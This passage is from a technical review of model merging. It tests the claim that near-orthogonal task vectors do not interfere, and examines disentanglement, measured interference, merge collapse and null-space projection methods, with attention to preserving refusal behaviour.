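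Disentanglement also seems to depend on pre-training. Starting from random weights, the same model averaged 48.5 percent on single tasks after ordinary fine-tuning, but the merged model scored 5.5 percent, about the same as the untrained network.

For a linearized network, *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* reduces the definition to a condition on gradients. Let J(x) be the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. A task vector τ does not affect another task if τᵀJ(x) = 0 for every input x in that task's region. The vector must be perpendicular to the gradients on the other task's inputs, which is different from being perpendicular to the other task's vector. In a single linear layer, the gradient condition is again Δx = 0.

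If an aligned base and a math vector were disentangled, and harmful prompts lay outside the math region, the merged model would answer those prompts exactly as the base does, which is the guarantee people want from orthogonality. But the regions overlap in practice. A request for malicious code is both a coding prompt and a harmful one, and disentanglement only requires the merged model to answer it as the base plus the code vector would, even if that model complies. Passing one test is also not enough, because *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (2026) found that the same merge can show conflict on some inputs and not on others.

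### The derivation that orthogonality suffices

The main theoretical support for orthogonality comes from Xiong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Model Merging via Adaptive Weight Disentanglement*. They define the merging gap for task i as the merged model's loss on that task minus the loss of the base with only task i's vector:

Gᵢ = Lᵢ(θ₀ + Σⱼ λⱼτⱼ) − Lᵢ(θ₀ + λᵢτᵢ)

Here θ₀ stands for the base weights. Next, they approximate each loss by a straight line, that is, by its value at θ₀ plus the inner product of its gradient there with the weight change. Everything that involves only task i cancels, which leaves

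Gᵢ ≈ Σⱼ≠ᵢ λⱼ⟨∇Lᵢ, τⱼ⟩

Computing this gradient takes training data, which people who merge models often do not have. Xiong and colleagues therefore replace it with kᵢτᵢ, where kᵢ is a negative number, on the grounds that a task vector is an accumulation of steps against the gradient. The gap becomes

Gᵢ ≈ kᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ λⱼ⟨τᵢ, τⱼ⟩

and it vanishes if all the task vectors are orthogonal.

The refusal example seems to contradict this because it compares the skill update with the safety update instead of the gradient. At the harmful input, the gradient of the refusal score has rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Its inner product with the skill update is −c, which is exactly the change in the score. The safety update has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), so it is at 45 degrees to the gradient, and its inner product with the skill update is 0. If the safety update had pointed along the gradient, its cosine with the skill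 update would have been −0.71, and the conflict would have been obvious.

The derivation rests on several assumptions, and safety strains all of them:

- The tasks' inputs do not overlap. Requests for malicious code violate this, as does any harmful request that draws on the donor's skill.
- A straight line describes the loss well. The CLIP experiments of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues count against this in general, and for an aligned base it fails completely. Safety training has already brought the safety loss close to a minimum, where the gradient is near zero, so the formula predicts almost no damage from any task vector, orthogonal or not. The damage comes from the curvature of the loss, which the derivation drops.
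- The gradient at the base is parallel to the task vector. Training follows many gradients, each computed at a new point, and AdamW, the optimizer behind the vision models that Xiong and colleagues merged, rescales the step for each weight. With an aligned base, the merge contains no safety vector that could replace the gradient in the first place.
- The average loss is what matters. A model's average loss on safety data may hardly move while it starts to comply with a few prompts, and an adaptive attacker searches for exactly those.

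Xiong and colleagues also built a merging method on the result. It subtracts the same short vector from every task vector, chosen to bring the cosines between them closer to zero. On eight image tasks with the smallest CLIP model, this raised the merged accuracy from 69.1 to 75.2 percent. The separate models averaged 90.8 percent, so most of the gap between merged and separate models remained. When the researchers instead made the task vectors less orthogonal, merged accuracy fell to 31.8 percent, even though the altered vectors still gave 90.6 percent on their own tasks.

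*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* cites this collapse as direct causal evidence that the cosine drives merge quality. This is doubtful because the length of the sum changed along with the angles. Adding eight altered vectors subtracts the common vector eight times, so a shift that is harmless in a single model can move the merged model far from the base. The derivation does not explain the collapse either. Subtracting a large common vector tends to make the cosines positive, and since kᵢ is negative, positive cosines should make the merged model's loss lower than the single-task model's.

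### Training for disentanglement

*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* treats orthogonality as a symptom. Suppose a pretrained model uses separate internal features for separate tasks. Fine-tuning on one task then leaves the other tasks' features alone, and under the linear approximation the model is disentangled. The same separation makes the corresponding columns of the model's weight matrices perpendicular. Orthogonality and disentanglement thus tend to occur together, but the paper warns that orthogonality "should not be seen as a direct cause". (The columns here belong to the pretrained weights, not to the task vectors.)

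The paper acknowledges that real tasks often share features, and that the guarantee fails when they do. Safety likely shares features with other tasks. For example, to refuse a request for malicious code, a model has to recognize that the code is malicious, which uses some of the same features that a code donor changes.

For such cases the paper proposes OrthoReg, a penalty that the trainer adds to the fine-tuning loss:

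penalty = Σ ‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖², summed over the layers

ΔW is the update to a layer and I is the identity matrix. The penalty pushes the columns of each update to be perpendicular to one another and to have length 1. It uses no information about the other tasks. The proof that it reduces interference assumes that the gradients on a task's individual inputs all point in nearly the same direction as its task vector. It also treats updates for different tasks as independent random draws, which are nearly orthogonal by chance. The overlaps that Xia measured between CLIP task vectors were far larger than chance would produce, so the independence assumption is hard to accept. The penalty also limits the length of each update, which may account for part of its benefit.

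OrthoReg improved merges of eight image tasks, raising accuracy from 70.3 to 73.4 percent for the smallest CLIP model and from 84.1 to 88.2 percent for the largest. The gains look larger as a share of single-task accuracy, which rose from 77.6 to 93.9 percent and from 89.2 to 100.1 percent. The paper takes the last figure as a sign that interference has almost disappeared. But the two sets of figures together imply that the penalty weakened the single-task models. For the smallest model, their average accuracy must have been roughly 78 percent with the penalty and 91 percent without it, so the merged model was being compared with a lower baseline. The penalty also has to be applied during the donor's training, so it cannot help someone who downloads a finished donor from a public hub.

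## Whether near-orthogonal updates interfere in practice

The second step of the argument for safe merging is that orthogonal weight changes do not interfere with each other's effects. The algebra does not guarantee this, but it could still be roughly true of trained models if conflicts like the ones constructed above are rare. Experimental results are mixed, partly because studies define "orthogonal" and "interfere" differently.

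### Two results in favor

Liu, Li and Zhou (2026) provide the most direct support in *GLOBA*. They merged versions of Llama-2 fine-tuned for math, code and instruction following, and they use a stricter definition of orthogonality than a zero cosine. Two weight changes count as completely orthogonal only if they both respond to perpendicular input directions and write to perpendicular output directions. The skill update in the refusal example would fail this test because it responds to the same input as the safety update.

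To find the completely orthogonal parts of two task vectors, Liu and colleagues build a set of input axes and a set of output axes that both vectors share. They write each vector as a grid, with a row for each output axis and a column for each input axis, and drop the weakest cells. A cell is completely orthogonal if the other vector has no remaining cells in the same row or column.

Liu and colleagues then added only these cells from one model to another. Across six merges of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the score changed by −1.0 to +2.2 percent relative to its previous value, and by no more than 1 percent in five of the six. For example, adding a code model's orthogonal cells to a math model lowered its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 51.63 to 51.48 percent. Adding the cells that both models had changed in the same direction lowered it to 5.38 percent.

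However, the orthogonal cells also contributed very little skill. When Liu and colleagues added an instruction model's orthogonal cells to a math model, the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, rose only from 13.0 to 13.4 percent. Adding all the retained cells raised it to 38.6 percent but lowered math accuracy from 49.2 to 45.6 percent. A change with almost no effect will pass any test for conflict, so we can learn little from this result about the parts of a task vector that supply the skills people want from merging.

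The grid also shows that separate effects can be far from additive. In the math and code merge, adding only the cells that the models had changed in opposite directions gave a math accuracy of zero, and adding only the same-direction cells gave 5.38 percent, as noted above. Adding every kind of cell together gave 43.14 percent. Liu and colleagues did not test refusal or any other safety behavior.

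*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* interprets near-zero cosines as a sign that there is little interference to remove. Its two donor models were trained with reinforcement learning on tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, one on easy tasks and the other on medium ones. Their task vectors had the cosines of up to 0.10 described earlier. On 168 held-out tasks, the donors completed 12.5 and 13.7 percent. A TIES merge completed 14.3 percent, a merge with a newer method called RAM+ completed 15.5 percent, and a model trained on both sets of tasks completed 16.1 percent. None of the differences among the five models was statistically significant.

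A tie on such a coarse score is weak evidence, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the jointly trained model alone runs from 10.7 to 21.4 percent. On a finer score, the share of each task's checks that a model passes, the jointly trained model averaged 0.54 and the better donor 0.52, but the merges averaged only 0.45 and 0.46. The paper attributes the merges' lower scores to averaging, since they tended to be closer to the mean of the two donors than to the better one. It also warns against reading much into the gap, which reverses on completed tasks and rests on one training run per model.

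Both donors were trained on the same kind of task, so their low cosine can't indicate separate skills. The researcher also looked for pairs of checkpoints with high skill and a lower cosine but found none, because every pair with a lower cosine included a donor that had barely trained. The researcher did not measure subspace overlap and lists this as a limitation.

### Measuring interference in the outputs

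A benchmark score can fall for many reasons, such as a merge coefficient that is too small. *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* instead measures functional interference directly, by comparing four models on the same prompt: the base, the base with task vector a, the base with task vector b, and the base with both. For each possible next token (a word or part of one), a language model computes a score called a logit, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If the effects of the two vectors simply added, the merged model's logits would be

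predicted logits = logits with a + logits with b − logits of the base

The base is subtracted once because the first two terms both contain it. The prediction uses the actual outputs of each single-vector model, so it already includes any nonlinearity in each vector's own effect. Any remaining difference between the prediction and the merged model's output comes from combining the vectors.

The researchers measure the gap between the predicted and actual probabilities with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they separate. To put the gap on a common scale, they divide it by how far the merge moved the model from the base:

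interaction ratio = divergence(merged, predicted) / divergence(merged, base)

They average the top and bottom separately over 60 prompts and 36 combinations of merge coefficients, from 0.2 to 1.2 for each vector.

Suppose a model chooses only between "Sorry" and "Sure", and the base model scores them equally. A safety vector raises the score of "Sorry" by 2, and a code vector lowers it by 1. Adding these effects gives "Sorry" a predicted lead of 1, or a probability of 73 percent. If the merged model instead gives "Sorry" a lead of 2, or 88 percent, the interaction ratio is about 20 percent. This counts as interference even though the merged model is more likely to refuse than predicted, because the ratio measures the size of a departure from addition, not whether the departure is harmful.

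The main comparison is between two merges that share a code vector, one adding a math vector and the other a safety vector. The researchers rescaled all task vectors to the same length so that a longer safety vector could not explain a difference. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the ratio on code prompts was 2.5 percent for code plus math and 8.5 percent for code plus safety. On math prompts, the ratios were 2.9 and 3.0 percent, respectively. How much a pair of vectors interferes can therefore depend on the input, which a single angle between them cannot capture.

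The gap on code and instruction prompts appeared in every model that the researchers tested:

| Model | Code prompts | Instruction prompts | Math prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.2 | 5.3 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, all weights trained | 4.4 | 3.0 | not measured |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.0 | 7.6 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.5 | 10.6 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9 | 5.3 | not measured |

The figures show how far, in percentage points, the ratio for code plus safety exceeds the ratio for code plus math. All the models use LoRA except the one in the second row, which also has the gap, so the gap is not specific to low-rank training.

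The ratio was only 0.1 to 0.5 percent when a code vector was paired with a random direction of the same length. Two code vectors from separate training runs had a ratio of 9.3 percent on code prompts, barely more than a code vector and a safety vector. Random directions, which are almost exactly perpendicular to any given vector, interfere about as little as one would expect from the argument for safe merging, but trained task vectors interfere far more.

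The pattern also held for new tasks. Before training adapters for summarization and translation, the researchers predicted that the adapters would interfere more with safety and instruction following than with math. All eight comparisons matched the prediction when averaged over six kinds of prompts. On code or math prompts alone, the prediction was no more accurate than guessing.

These results are limited evidence about refusal. The safety adapter learned to imitate answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of responses with safety labels, and the researchers added it to base models with no safety training of their own. They did not measure how often the merged models complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. The main measurement covers only the first token of the answer, which is relevant to refusal, but the largest gaps came from prompts about code and general instructions.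 On a public set of safety prompts, half of them unsafe, the gap was 4.0 points.

### A prompt format that hides the interference

The measured interference also depends on the prompt's format. Every training example was wrapped in the Alpaca template, a fixed text that introduces an instruction and marks where the answer begins. On 60 public code prompts, the gap between the two merges on the 1.5-billion-parameter model was 6.9 points without the template and 0.3 points with it.

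The researchers expected any instruction format to have this effect, but the gap grew to 12.5 points when they tried Qwen2.5's own chat template, which had not been used to train the adapters. A developer who tests a merge only in the training template could therefore miss interference that appears on other inputs. Tests that run the generated code were also uninformative. On one such benchmark, the difference in interference was 4.1 points, with a confidence interval from −2.4 to 12.6.

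*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026), a companion study by one of the same researchers, traced the disappearance to the ratio's denominator. The training template made both adapters much more active, which increased the denominator about 13-fold, from 0.025 to 0.32. The ratio fell even though the absolute interference did not shrink. Two other instruction templates had the same effect, while a neutral prefix of equal length did not.

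The interference is only partly hidden. Someone who always uses the training template may never notice it, because the adapters' intended effects are much larger. But an attacker can often choose a different format, and then the measurement without the template is the relevant one. The masking also fails when more task vectors are merged. Zhu found that the ratio under the same template rose from 0.003 with two task vectors to 0.82 with six.

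### Angles as predictors

None of these measurements directly tests whether a near-orthogonal pair interferes, because *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* does not report the cosine between its code and safety vectors. In the paper's 0.5-billion-parameter model, the average cosine between adapters was only 0.0045 higher when they were trained on the same task from different random seeds than when they were trained on different tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the difference was 0.018. Yet code plus safety exceeded code plus math by about 6 points on code prompts in both models. Cosines barely separate same-task pairs from different-task pairs, so it is not surprising that they miss finer distinctions.

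Zhu tested the cosine as a predictor across all 15 pairs of six tasks. Zhu used six pairs to determine whether a higher cosine should mean more or less interference, then tested the prediction on the other nine. There, the cosine's correlation with measured interference was 0.25. A measure taken from the models' activations, which sums the non-additive part across layers, had a correlation of about 0.65. Neither figure is precise, because there were only nine test pairs and they share adapters.

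Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026), in *PermDoRA*, reach a similar conclusion from weaker evidence. They trained separate adapters for different fields of knowledge on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, then merged two or three at a time. They compared plain averaging with a method meant to reduce interference by averaging the directions of the updates separately from their lengths. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the two methods tied, and the angles between adapters did not predict accuracy.

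But the merged Llama models answered only about 0.5 percent of the questions correctly under either method, and the Mistral models about 1.2 percent. Accuracy that low leaves almost no variation for the angle between updates to predict. The comparison of methods is also less informative than it looks, because both methods give the same direction for two updates of equal length, whatever the angle between them. *PermDoRA* attributes the tie to nearly parallel updates, but that is hard to reconcile with its own average cosine of about 0.15 on Llama, an angle of roughly 81 degrees. It is more telling that adapters this close to perpendicular still merged so badly. In a separate test on three of the fields, single adapters had raised accuracy from 0.7 to 12.4 percent.

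In *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested whether enforcing orthogonality reduces interference in an image generator. They trained 30 adapters, each of which teaches the model one concept, and merged them in pairs. For each entry of a layer's output, their method randomly keeps the contribution of at most one adapter. The two adapters' changes to the output therefore have an inner product of exactly zero on every input, which orthogonal weights alone don't guarantee.

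Erasing entries damages images by itself, so Zhang and colleagues included a control that erases just as many entries but chooses them independently for each adapter. Five participants judged which of two images better showed both concepts, for 1,740 images per method. They preferred the orthogonal version to the control in 52.7 percent of cases, which matches its slightly better image quality. But in 81.3 percent of cases they preferred plain addition, which leaves the interference in place, to the orthogonal version. An automatic measure of image content found little difference between the methods.

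Orthogonality at each layer thus did not keep the two concepts any more separate in the final image. One likely reason is that later layers receive both adapters' outputs together and can mix them again. Image concepts are very different from refusal, but the experiment is valuable because it deliberately varies orthogonality and controls for the side effects, while most other studies only correlate angles with outcomes.

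### Collapse without interference

Interference may also be the wrong thing to worry about. Zhu ran merged models while subtracting the non-additive part from their internal activations, which forces the two task vectors' effects to add at that point. In a working merge of code and safety, doing this near the output removed up to 56 percent of the measured interference, but doing it in early layers had almost no effect because later layers recreated the non-additive part.

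Zhu then did the same to collapsed merges, which had lost most of their ability. In a small model, the code score did not change. A 7-billion-parameter model recovered at most 4 percent of what it had lost. Even when he removed the non-additive part at every position throughout a run, the model stayed broken. The separate effects of the task vectors, added together, were enough to ruin it. The same can happen in a single linear layer, where interference is always zero.

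If the separate effects of the task vectors cause the damage, the size of the vectors should matter more than the angle between them. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, found this in 22 merges from four model families. They call a merge destructive if its average score on six benchmarks is more than 10 points below the base model's, or if it becomes very bad at predicting ordinary text. Seven merges were destructive, and the other 15 stayed within about a point of the base model or improved on it.

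For each weight, Lee and colleagues compute the variance of the changes across the donors. They average this variance over the weights, divide by the number of donors, take the square root and multiply by the merge coefficient. The score grows with both the disagreement between the donors and the size of their changes. A threshold on this score caught five of the seven destructive merges and raised no false alarms. With the threshold fixed, they predicted the outcomes of 14 merges in advance and were right about 12.

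A score based on the total size of the changes, without regard to direction, separated all 22 outcomes perfectly. Contrary to expectation, donors that scored higher on measures of directional disagreement tended to give harmless merges. For two task vectors of equal length, the paper's main measure of disagreement equals (1 − cos)/2, so the destructive merges tended to have higher cosines. The merge that Lee and colleagues study most closely, of math and code versions of Qwen2.5-7B, had an average cosine of 0.26 and fell from 68.0 to 49.5. Taken alone, these results would fit the view that near-orthogonal vectors merge safely.

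Two other merges show why the angle is still a poor guide. Each combined a model with a further-trained version of itself, so the donors' changes rarely had opposite signs. The Llama-3.1 pair improved on its base from 59.3 to 64.5, while the Qwen2.5 pair fell from 68.1 to 39.3. The main difference was that the Qwen2.5 changes were far larger. Lee and colleagues also shrank the combined math and code update to 2.2 percent of its length, which leaves every angle as it was, and the average returned to 68.1. (An update that small adds hardly any skill, so this is a control and not a remedy.)

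The researchers also caused a collapse by training for longer. They trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Japanese web text and another on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, the merge scored 55.4, compared with 56.1 for the base model. After roughly another billion tokens each at five times the learning rate, both donors had improved in their own fields, but the merge scored only 35.8, as the researchers had predicted from the size of the changes.

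Most merges in use have not collapsed, and for those a size threshold offers little reassurance about safety, because a model can keep its benchmark average to within a point and still answer requests it used to refuse. Lee and colleagues judge whether a merge is harmless by general ability. They did not measure safety behavior, and they advise testing it separately.

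## How null-space projection merging works

Near-orthogonal task vectors can still change what a model does, so some merging methods impose a stricter condition. Before adding a task vector, they remove the part of it that acts on a chosen set of inputs. Xia connects this idea to continual learning, in which one model learns several tasks in sequence. Gradient Projection Memory, a continual-learning method, stores the input directions that earlier tasks used and removes them from every later training step.

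In merging, the same operation applies to a finished weight change Δ:

Δ̃ = Δ(I − QQᵀ)

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors in the layer's input space. Multiplying an input by QQᵀ keeps only the part in their span, so multiplying it by I − QQᵀ removes that part. For any input x in the span, Δ̃x = 0, so the projected change doesn't change the layer's output on x.

The methods differ mainly in where Q comes from. Vector-based methods compute it from the other task vectors in the merge and need no data. Activation-based methods run a model on example texts, record each layer's inputs, and compute Q from those.

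### Projecting task vectors off one another

Xia's Joint Null-Space Projection (JNSP) is a vector-based method with only one setting, the number of directions r to keep per task. It treats each weight matrix separately:

1. Compute the SVD of every task's weight change Δᵢ and keep its r leading right singular vectors, which are input directions. Xia uses r = 16.
2. For task i, put the vectors of all the other tasks side by side. With eight tasks, this gives 7 × 16 = 112 columns.
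3. Replace these columns with perpendicular ones of length one that span the same space. This is the matrix Qᵢ.
4. Project the change of task i, which gives Δ̃ᵢ = Δᵢ(I − QᵢQᵢᵀ).
5. After doing this for every task, add all the projected changes to the base weights at full strength.

For eight versions of a CLIP model, the whole merge took about a minute on an ordinary processor.

Projection can reduce interference between tasks, but it can also weaken each task's own effect. Suppose task A's change responds only to the input direction (1, 0) and task B's only to (0.6, 0.8). If we add both changes as they are, the input (1, 0) triggers A at full strength and B at 0.6. Removing B's direction from A leaves (0.64, −0.48), and removing A's direction from B leaves (0, 0.8). Each task's input now triggers only that task's change, but at 0.64 of its original strength. JNSP does not protect a task's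 own leading directions, so it removes whatever they share with other tasks.

Task Singular Vectors (Gargiulo et al., 2025) handles the overlap differently. As Xia describes it, the method keeps only each task's dominant singular vectors and then decorrelates them across tasks. In the example, this would turn the two input directions away from each other by equal angles until they were perpendicular, at about (0.95, −0.32) and (0.32, 0.95). Each task would keep 95 percent of its effect on its own input, but some interference would remain, since each would still respond to the other task's input at 0.32, down from 0.6. The method also discards each task's weak directions, whereas JNSP keeps them unless another task uses them strongly.

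JNSP averaged 89.45 percent accuracy on the eight image tasks, compared with 75.23 percent for task arithmetic at its best merge coefficient and 87.22 percent for Xia's own implementation of Task Singular Vectors. The lead over task arithmetic is large and also appeared with two other CLIP models and a separately trained set of checkpoints. The lead over other projection methods is less certain. The published scores are 89.01 percent for Task Singular Vectors and 89.9 percent for AlphaMerging, which projects on the output side, but they come from different checkpoints and Xia could not reproduce them. Xia also chose r = 16 based on accuracy on the same eight tasks.

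When Xia added the eight task vectors with a coefficient of 1 and no projection, accuracy fell to 26.54 percent, although the vectors' mean cosine was only 0.083. Projection gives higher accuracy at the same coefficient because of which directions it removes. It also shortens the sum to roughly two thirds of its former length, but that does not explain the difference, since task arithmetic with a coefficient of 0.5 shortens the sum even more and still averages only about 60 percent.

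Most of the benefit seems to come from directions that many tasks share. As a control, Xia removed the same 16 directions from every task, using the leading input directions of the summed task vectors. This merge reached 86.51 percent, about three quarters of the way from TIES (77.57 percent) to JNSP. The remaining gain is consistent with each pair of tasks having its own conflicts, but the control does not prove this.

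These tests are also easier than an ordinary conversation. Each task keeps its own final classification layer, and the evaluation sends every image to the right one, so the merged model never has to identify the task. A chat model, however, has to classify a request as harmful before it can refuse it.

### Merging models one at a time

Xia also tried a sequential version, which projects each task vector only off those that came before it. With 8 directions per task, its accuracy was 69.64 percent, compared with 88.03 percent for the joint version with the same number of directions. The loss is therefore 18.4 points. (The 89.45 percent above is for 16 directions, so it is not the right comparison.)

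The first task in the order, handwritten digits, kept an accuracy of 99.59 percent. The last, scene recognition, fell from 71.38 percent in the joint merge to 36.14 percent in the sequential one. Its task vector is projected off all seven others in both versions, so its own weight change is identical. The loss must therefore come from the other seven changes, which in the sequential version still act on the inputs that scene recognition uses. Projecting a task vector reduces its interference with other tasks, but their changes can still interfere with the projected task.

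To protect refusal in a merge that contains a safety vector, one likewise has to project the capability vectors off the directions the safety vector uses. Projecting the safety vector off the capability vectors only removes part of the safety update and leaves the rest unprotected.

*Null-Space Filtering for Data-Free Continual Model Merging* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents NUFILT, a method for merging models that arrive one after another when the developer keeps only the merged model. At each step, NUFILT subtracts the original base from the current merged model to get the accumulated update. It then takes the leading right singular vectors of this update as the columns of Q and forms the projection P = I − QQᵀ.

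NUFILT then tries to recover what the projection deleted. It trains a small low-rank adapter, BA, and adds the new task vector τ to the merged model in the form

τ(P + BA)

The training objective uses only the weights. It rewards the merged model for matching the new task's fine-tuned model along that task's main directions and penalizes changes along the directions of earlier tasks. After training, the whole expression folds into the existing weight matrix, so the merged model stays the same size.

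Qiu and colleagues report that NUFILT's average accuracy is 4 to 7 percent higher than that of two earlier methods, on both image and language tasks. Xia's sequential version had no adapter, so its collapse doesn't test NUFILT. NUFILT's result still depends on the order of the models, because each new vector is projected away from the earlier ones, but not the reverse.

Neither JNSP nor NUFILT protects the safety behavior of an aligned base, because both compute Q only from changes made after the base's safety training. Even after either method projects it, a capability vector could still change how the model responds to every harmful prompt.

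### When the shared directions are useful

When Xia applied JNSP to the eight RoBERTa-large language models, the merged model's average score was 31.43, compared with 59.70 for task arithmetic. Part of this gap comes from the merge coefficient, since task arithmetic used 0.2 while JNSP adds its vectors at full strength. Without projection, the same vectors at full strength scored 39.76, so projection lowered the score by about 8 points.

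The language task vectors overlapped slightly less than the vision ones, so greater overlap cannot be the reason. The projection did not delete more from the language models either, since their combined update kept 42.7 percent of the summed lengths of the original vectors, compared with 30.4 percent for the image models. The deleted directions may contain structure that every language task needs, but Xia did not test this explanation.

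Results from a modified version of the method partly support this explanation. Xia split each task vector into two parts, one along the directions that all eight tasks share and one containing the remainder. Xia then averaged the shared parts, added that average once and projected only the remainders, which raised the score to 69.45. But Xia chose the number of shared directions by trying five values on the same tasks. On one of those tasks, judging whether two questions are duplicates, the modified version scored 31.5, while plain addition scored 80.4.

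Two tasks whose vectors share a direction, or have a high cosine, can help each other rather than conflict, but JNSP removes the overlap in either case. If a code donor and a safety vector both strengthen the features that identify malicious code, projecting them off each other could weaken both the coding skill and the refusal.

### Why a task vector can stand in for data

The null-space condition concerns a task's inputs, but vector-based methods don't use any. They work because the weight changes from training contain information about the inputs. One gradient step on an input x changes a linear layer's weights by a multiple of gxᵀ, where g is the gradient at the layer's output, so every row of the change is a multiple of x. After many steps, each row of the total change is a weighted sum of the inputs that the layer received during training.

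Qiu and colleagues build on this relation between task vectors and inputs. They write a layer's task vector as

τ = BH + E

The rows of H are inputs from the task, B holds the weights of the sums (unrelated to the adapter above), and E is whatever does not fit this pattern. Their theorem shows that if E is small compared with the weakest direction in BH, the leading right singular vectors of τ nearly cover the space of the task's inputs. In CLIP models fine-tuned on eight datasets, they also found that each task vector's directions matched the inputs from its own dataset much better than those from most others, although similar datasets, such as the two satellite collections, also overlapped.

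Vector-based projection therefore approximates activation-based projection, and the approximation is better when E is smaller. Vector-based projection also covers only inputs that resemble the training data. If a safety vector comes from training on plainly worded harmful requests, its directions may not include those that a disguised request uses.

### Protecting the format of a model's reasoning

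*RAIN-Merging* uses recorded inputs instead. It starts with a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking between an opening and a closing marker before it answers. To make this model better at following instructions, the method adds the task vector of an instruction-following model, which answers directly without these markers.

The earlier measurements showed that the leading output directions of the two task vectors were nearly orthogonal. But simply adding the instruction vector to a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model left 6.4 percent of its outputs on an instruction-following test without the closing marker, which a program needs to tell the reasoning from the answer. *RAIN-Merging* states that orthogonality in parameter space "is not sufficient" to preserve this behavior. The result is a direct counterexample to the second step of the argument for safe merging, involving an easily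 checked behavior.

To protect the format, the researchers ran the reasoning model on 150 examples from mathematics, code and science and recorded the inputs to each weight matrix at the markers. They then removed every part of the instruction vector that acts on those inputs. The paper writes the projection for a weight matrix flattened into one long list:

P = I − Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁺Φ

Multiplying the flattened weight change by Φ gives the output changes at all the recorded positions. The ⁺ denotes a generalized inverse. For a full weight matrix, the projection is the same as multiplying Δ by I − QQᵀ, where the columns of Q span the recorded inputs. The published algorithm adds an identity matrix before inverting, which keeps the calculation stable but leaves part of the change in place along directions in which the recorded inputs are weak.

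A second stage uses another 365 examples to set a separate merge coefficient for each attention head, the component through which a token draws on earlier tokens. The coefficient is higher if the head attends to the instructions while the model generates the parts of the answer they govern, and lower if it attends to them during other parts.

### The bound on output change

*RAIN-Merging* also gives a bound on how much the projected merge can change the model's predictions at the markers. Let u be the change in the logits at a marker. The first part of the proof shows that

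KL ≤ ‖u‖² / 8

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. The second part bounds the change in the logits:

‖u‖ ≤ C₁‖ΦΔ‖ + C₂‖Δ‖²

C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the network, and Δ is the flattened weight change. The first term is the direct effect of the change on the recorded inputs, and projection makes it zero. The second term is the remainder, which comes from the curvature of the network and which projection does not remove. Combining the two results gives

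KL ≤ C₂²‖Δ̃‖⁴ / 8

Halving the merge coefficient reduces the bound to a sixteenth of its value. For a long task vector, though, the bound can be too loose to rule out a large change, and without a value for C₂ it cannot be used to certify any particular merge.

The second inequality also assumes that the logits at a marker depend, to a first approximation, only on what the weight changes do at the markers. Transformers do not generally satisfy this assumption, because attention also brings in information from earlier tokens, which the projection does not protect. For example, the merge may change the matrix that computes what each token passes on to later ones. Even if this change has no effect on the marker's own input, it can alter what the marker receives from every earlier token, in direct proportion to the size of the change. Extending the projection to all the tokens of a prompt would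 remove both this effect and the remainder, but would leave far less of the task vector.

The measurements are therefore better evidence than the bound. On validation examples, the divergence in probabilities around the markers was 0.1224 with plain addition and only 0.0065 with the projected merge. The share of outputs without a closing marker fell from 6.4 percent to zero.

The projected merge also performed better overall:

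| Model (7 billion parameters) | Instruction following | Reasoning and general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | 44.12 | 51.03 |
| Instruction-following model | 52.92 | 43.32 |
| Task arithmetic | 45.96 | 49.59 |
| *RAIN-Merging* without projection | 47.62 | 52.44 |
| *RAIN-Merging* | 48.11 | 55.59 |

The merge gained a little under half of the instruction-following model's advantage. Projection accounts for about 3 points in the last column and half a point in the other. Here, protecting one behavior did not weaken the new skill, probably because the markers use few of the input directions that instruction following needs.

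### Protecting an agent's behavior

*M2A* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies the same projection to a coding agent, which repeatedly generates reasoning, calls a tool such as a file search, and reads the result. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to do this and wanted to add the mathematical reasoning of another model with the same base.

Plain addition disrupted the loop. The merged agent wrote 837 tokens of reasoning per step instead of 253, and took 87 steps per task instead of 175. It solved 47.6 percent of the 500 real software issues in SWE-Bench Verified, up from 44.0 percent, so the benchmark score alone would not have shown how much the agent's behavior had changed.

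To preserve the loop, M2A protects the moments when the agent switches between thinking and acting. The researchers took 100 steps from the agent's runs and recorded the layer inputs at the markers that open or close a stretch of thinking or a tool call, along with those at the five tokens after each opening marker and the five before each closing one. They computed Q from an SVD of these inputs and multiplied the reasoning vector by I − QQᵀ. The result is the closest matrix to the original weight change among those that don't change the layer's outputs on the protected inputs.

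M2A also controls the size of the added vector. In each layer, it rescales the reasoning vector to the length of the agent's task vector and multiplies it by a single number β. As β grew, the agent's reasoning lengthened steadily, without the sudden jumps that occurred with the other merging methods.

Finally, M2A skips every layer in which the cosine between the two task vectors is below the average across layers (about 0.03). The orthogonality argument would imply the opposite, since the skipped layers presumably include those in which the vectors are closest to perpendicular. Merging all layers gave a lower solve rate than this selection, as did merging only the ten layers with the highest cosines (45.6 percent), so a higher cosine is not always better.

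With all these parts, the agent solved 51.2 percent of the problems, took 178 steps per task and wrote 327 tokens of reasoning per step. Wang and colleagues removed three components in turn, and removing the projection made the largest difference. The full method also raised a Llama-3.1 agent's score from 17.6 to 23.0 percent, and the Qwen3 agent's score on GAIA, a test of general assistants, from 73.3 to 78.8 percent.

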